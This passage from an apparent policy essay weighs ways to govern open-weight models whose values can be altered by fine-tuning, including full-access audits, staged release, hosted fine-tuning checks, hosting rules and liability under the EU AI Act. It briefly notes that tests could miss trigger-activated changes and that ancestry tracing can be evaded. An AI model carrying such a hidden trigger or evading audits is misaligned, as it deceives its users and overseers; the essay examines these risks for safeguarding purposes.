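| Fine-tuning only on the company's servers | Stops crude attempts and allows withdrawal | Weak when the data look harmless | Users can adapt the model but depend on the company |
| Stricter hosting policies | Makes stripped copies harder to find | Weak unless platforms test opinions | Small if the rules are narrow |
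| Liability for modifiers | Deters people whom victims can identify | Limited by the difficulty of proving harm | Could discourage harmless changes |

**Testing altered versions.** The best guess of the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers is that the two most important measures for open models are full-access audits and filtering training data. In a full-access audit, outsiders receive the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as they can, which isn't possible in a test limited to prompts and answers.

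An audit also needs a standard for deciding what to do with the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI applied its own standard in deciding to release gpt-oss, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Agreeing on a standard for values would be even harder. Nearly any open model would fail a test of whether someone can change its values, so failing that test could not be enough to block a release. A marginal-risk test for values would be a better basis for the decision.

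**Staged release.** Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions and some weights may in future go only to verified users. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to more people through an API, and finally as published weights. The delay gives defenders time to repair software, but no comparable repair would protect people who might talk to a propaganda chatbot. The API stage could at least reveal how people try to misuse the model.

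In the EU, a developer can check who downloads a model and still release it under an open licence, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly. But an open licence allows each recipient to pass the weights on, so the checks would cover only downloads from the developer. To keep the weights among verified users, a developer would have to forbid redistribution and give up the exemptions for open licences, and a single leak would still make the model public.

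If a released model turns out to be harmful, the UK institute suggests withdrawing it and offering a safer replacement, so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner. This might work well for ordinary users, but people who prefer the harmful version can keep it.

Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate form of release because customers can adapt the model while the company keeps control of the weights. The company may also remain legally responsible. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model through an API, which suggests that the company rather than its customer could count as the modifier.

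Screening the training data is the weak part of this arrangement, because data that look harmless, such as Graham and colleagues' answers about music, can pass. Testing the tuned model would work better. The company could ask the tuned and original models the same questions on subjects absent from the training data, and investigate any large difference. This comparison should detect a music assistant that has acquired strong views on immigration, but it would miss a change that appears only in response to a trigger known to the customer.

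The test also can't determine whether the customer wanted the change. A religious publisher might be pleased that its assistant had become more conservative about family life. The company would have to decide whether to allow the change, which would give it back the control over values that it loses by releasing weights. The hospital would also have to upload its training data. And customers can use such a service only while the company offers it. OpenAI, for example, decided to close its own service.

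**Hosting policies.** Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is whoever develops a model and uploads it, so a hosting platform has no provider's duties for other people's models. A hobbyist who shares an altered model for free may have none either, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

Platforms could ask uploaders to name the original model and the data they used. People who deliberately made propaganda models would lie, but honest answers would help users find accidental changes. Platforms could check some claims by tracing a model's ancestry, although the UK institute warns that people can get around these techniques with some effort. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, so testing the opinions of every one would be expensive. Testing the few hundred with the most downloads would be manageable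 and cover more of the likely harm. If platforms published the results instead of removing models with unusual values, users could still choose those models.

The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and responsibility along the chain from developer to user remains unsettled. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses this with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A new law could treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, however little compute they used. This would avoid the problem with the one-third test and make the person who chose the data responsible.

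Holding the modifier liable would work best when a stripped model helped someone commit a crime and the modifier had advertised it for that purpose. Courts can rarely compensate someone for a shift in political opinions, and it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a person's beliefs. Broad liability could also punish a small business whose workplace data had unexpected effects. Holding the original developer liable for every later change would be worse for openness, because the developer can't control those changes and might stop releasing weights. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for open-weight releases. Safe harbours usually protect people who meet set conditions, and publishing tests of altered versions could be a reasonable condition here.

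When a model's values have been altered, holding the deployer responsible would probably be more effective than holding the modifier responsible, because the harm depends mostly on how many people the model reaches. A company that builds a model into a product for the EU market already has to meet the AI Act's rules for AI systems, even if it is not the model's provider. The operator of a companion app with half a million users can test what the model recommends, tell users whose values it reflects and pay damages if it breaks the law, whereas a court may never find the anonymous person who uploaded the weights.
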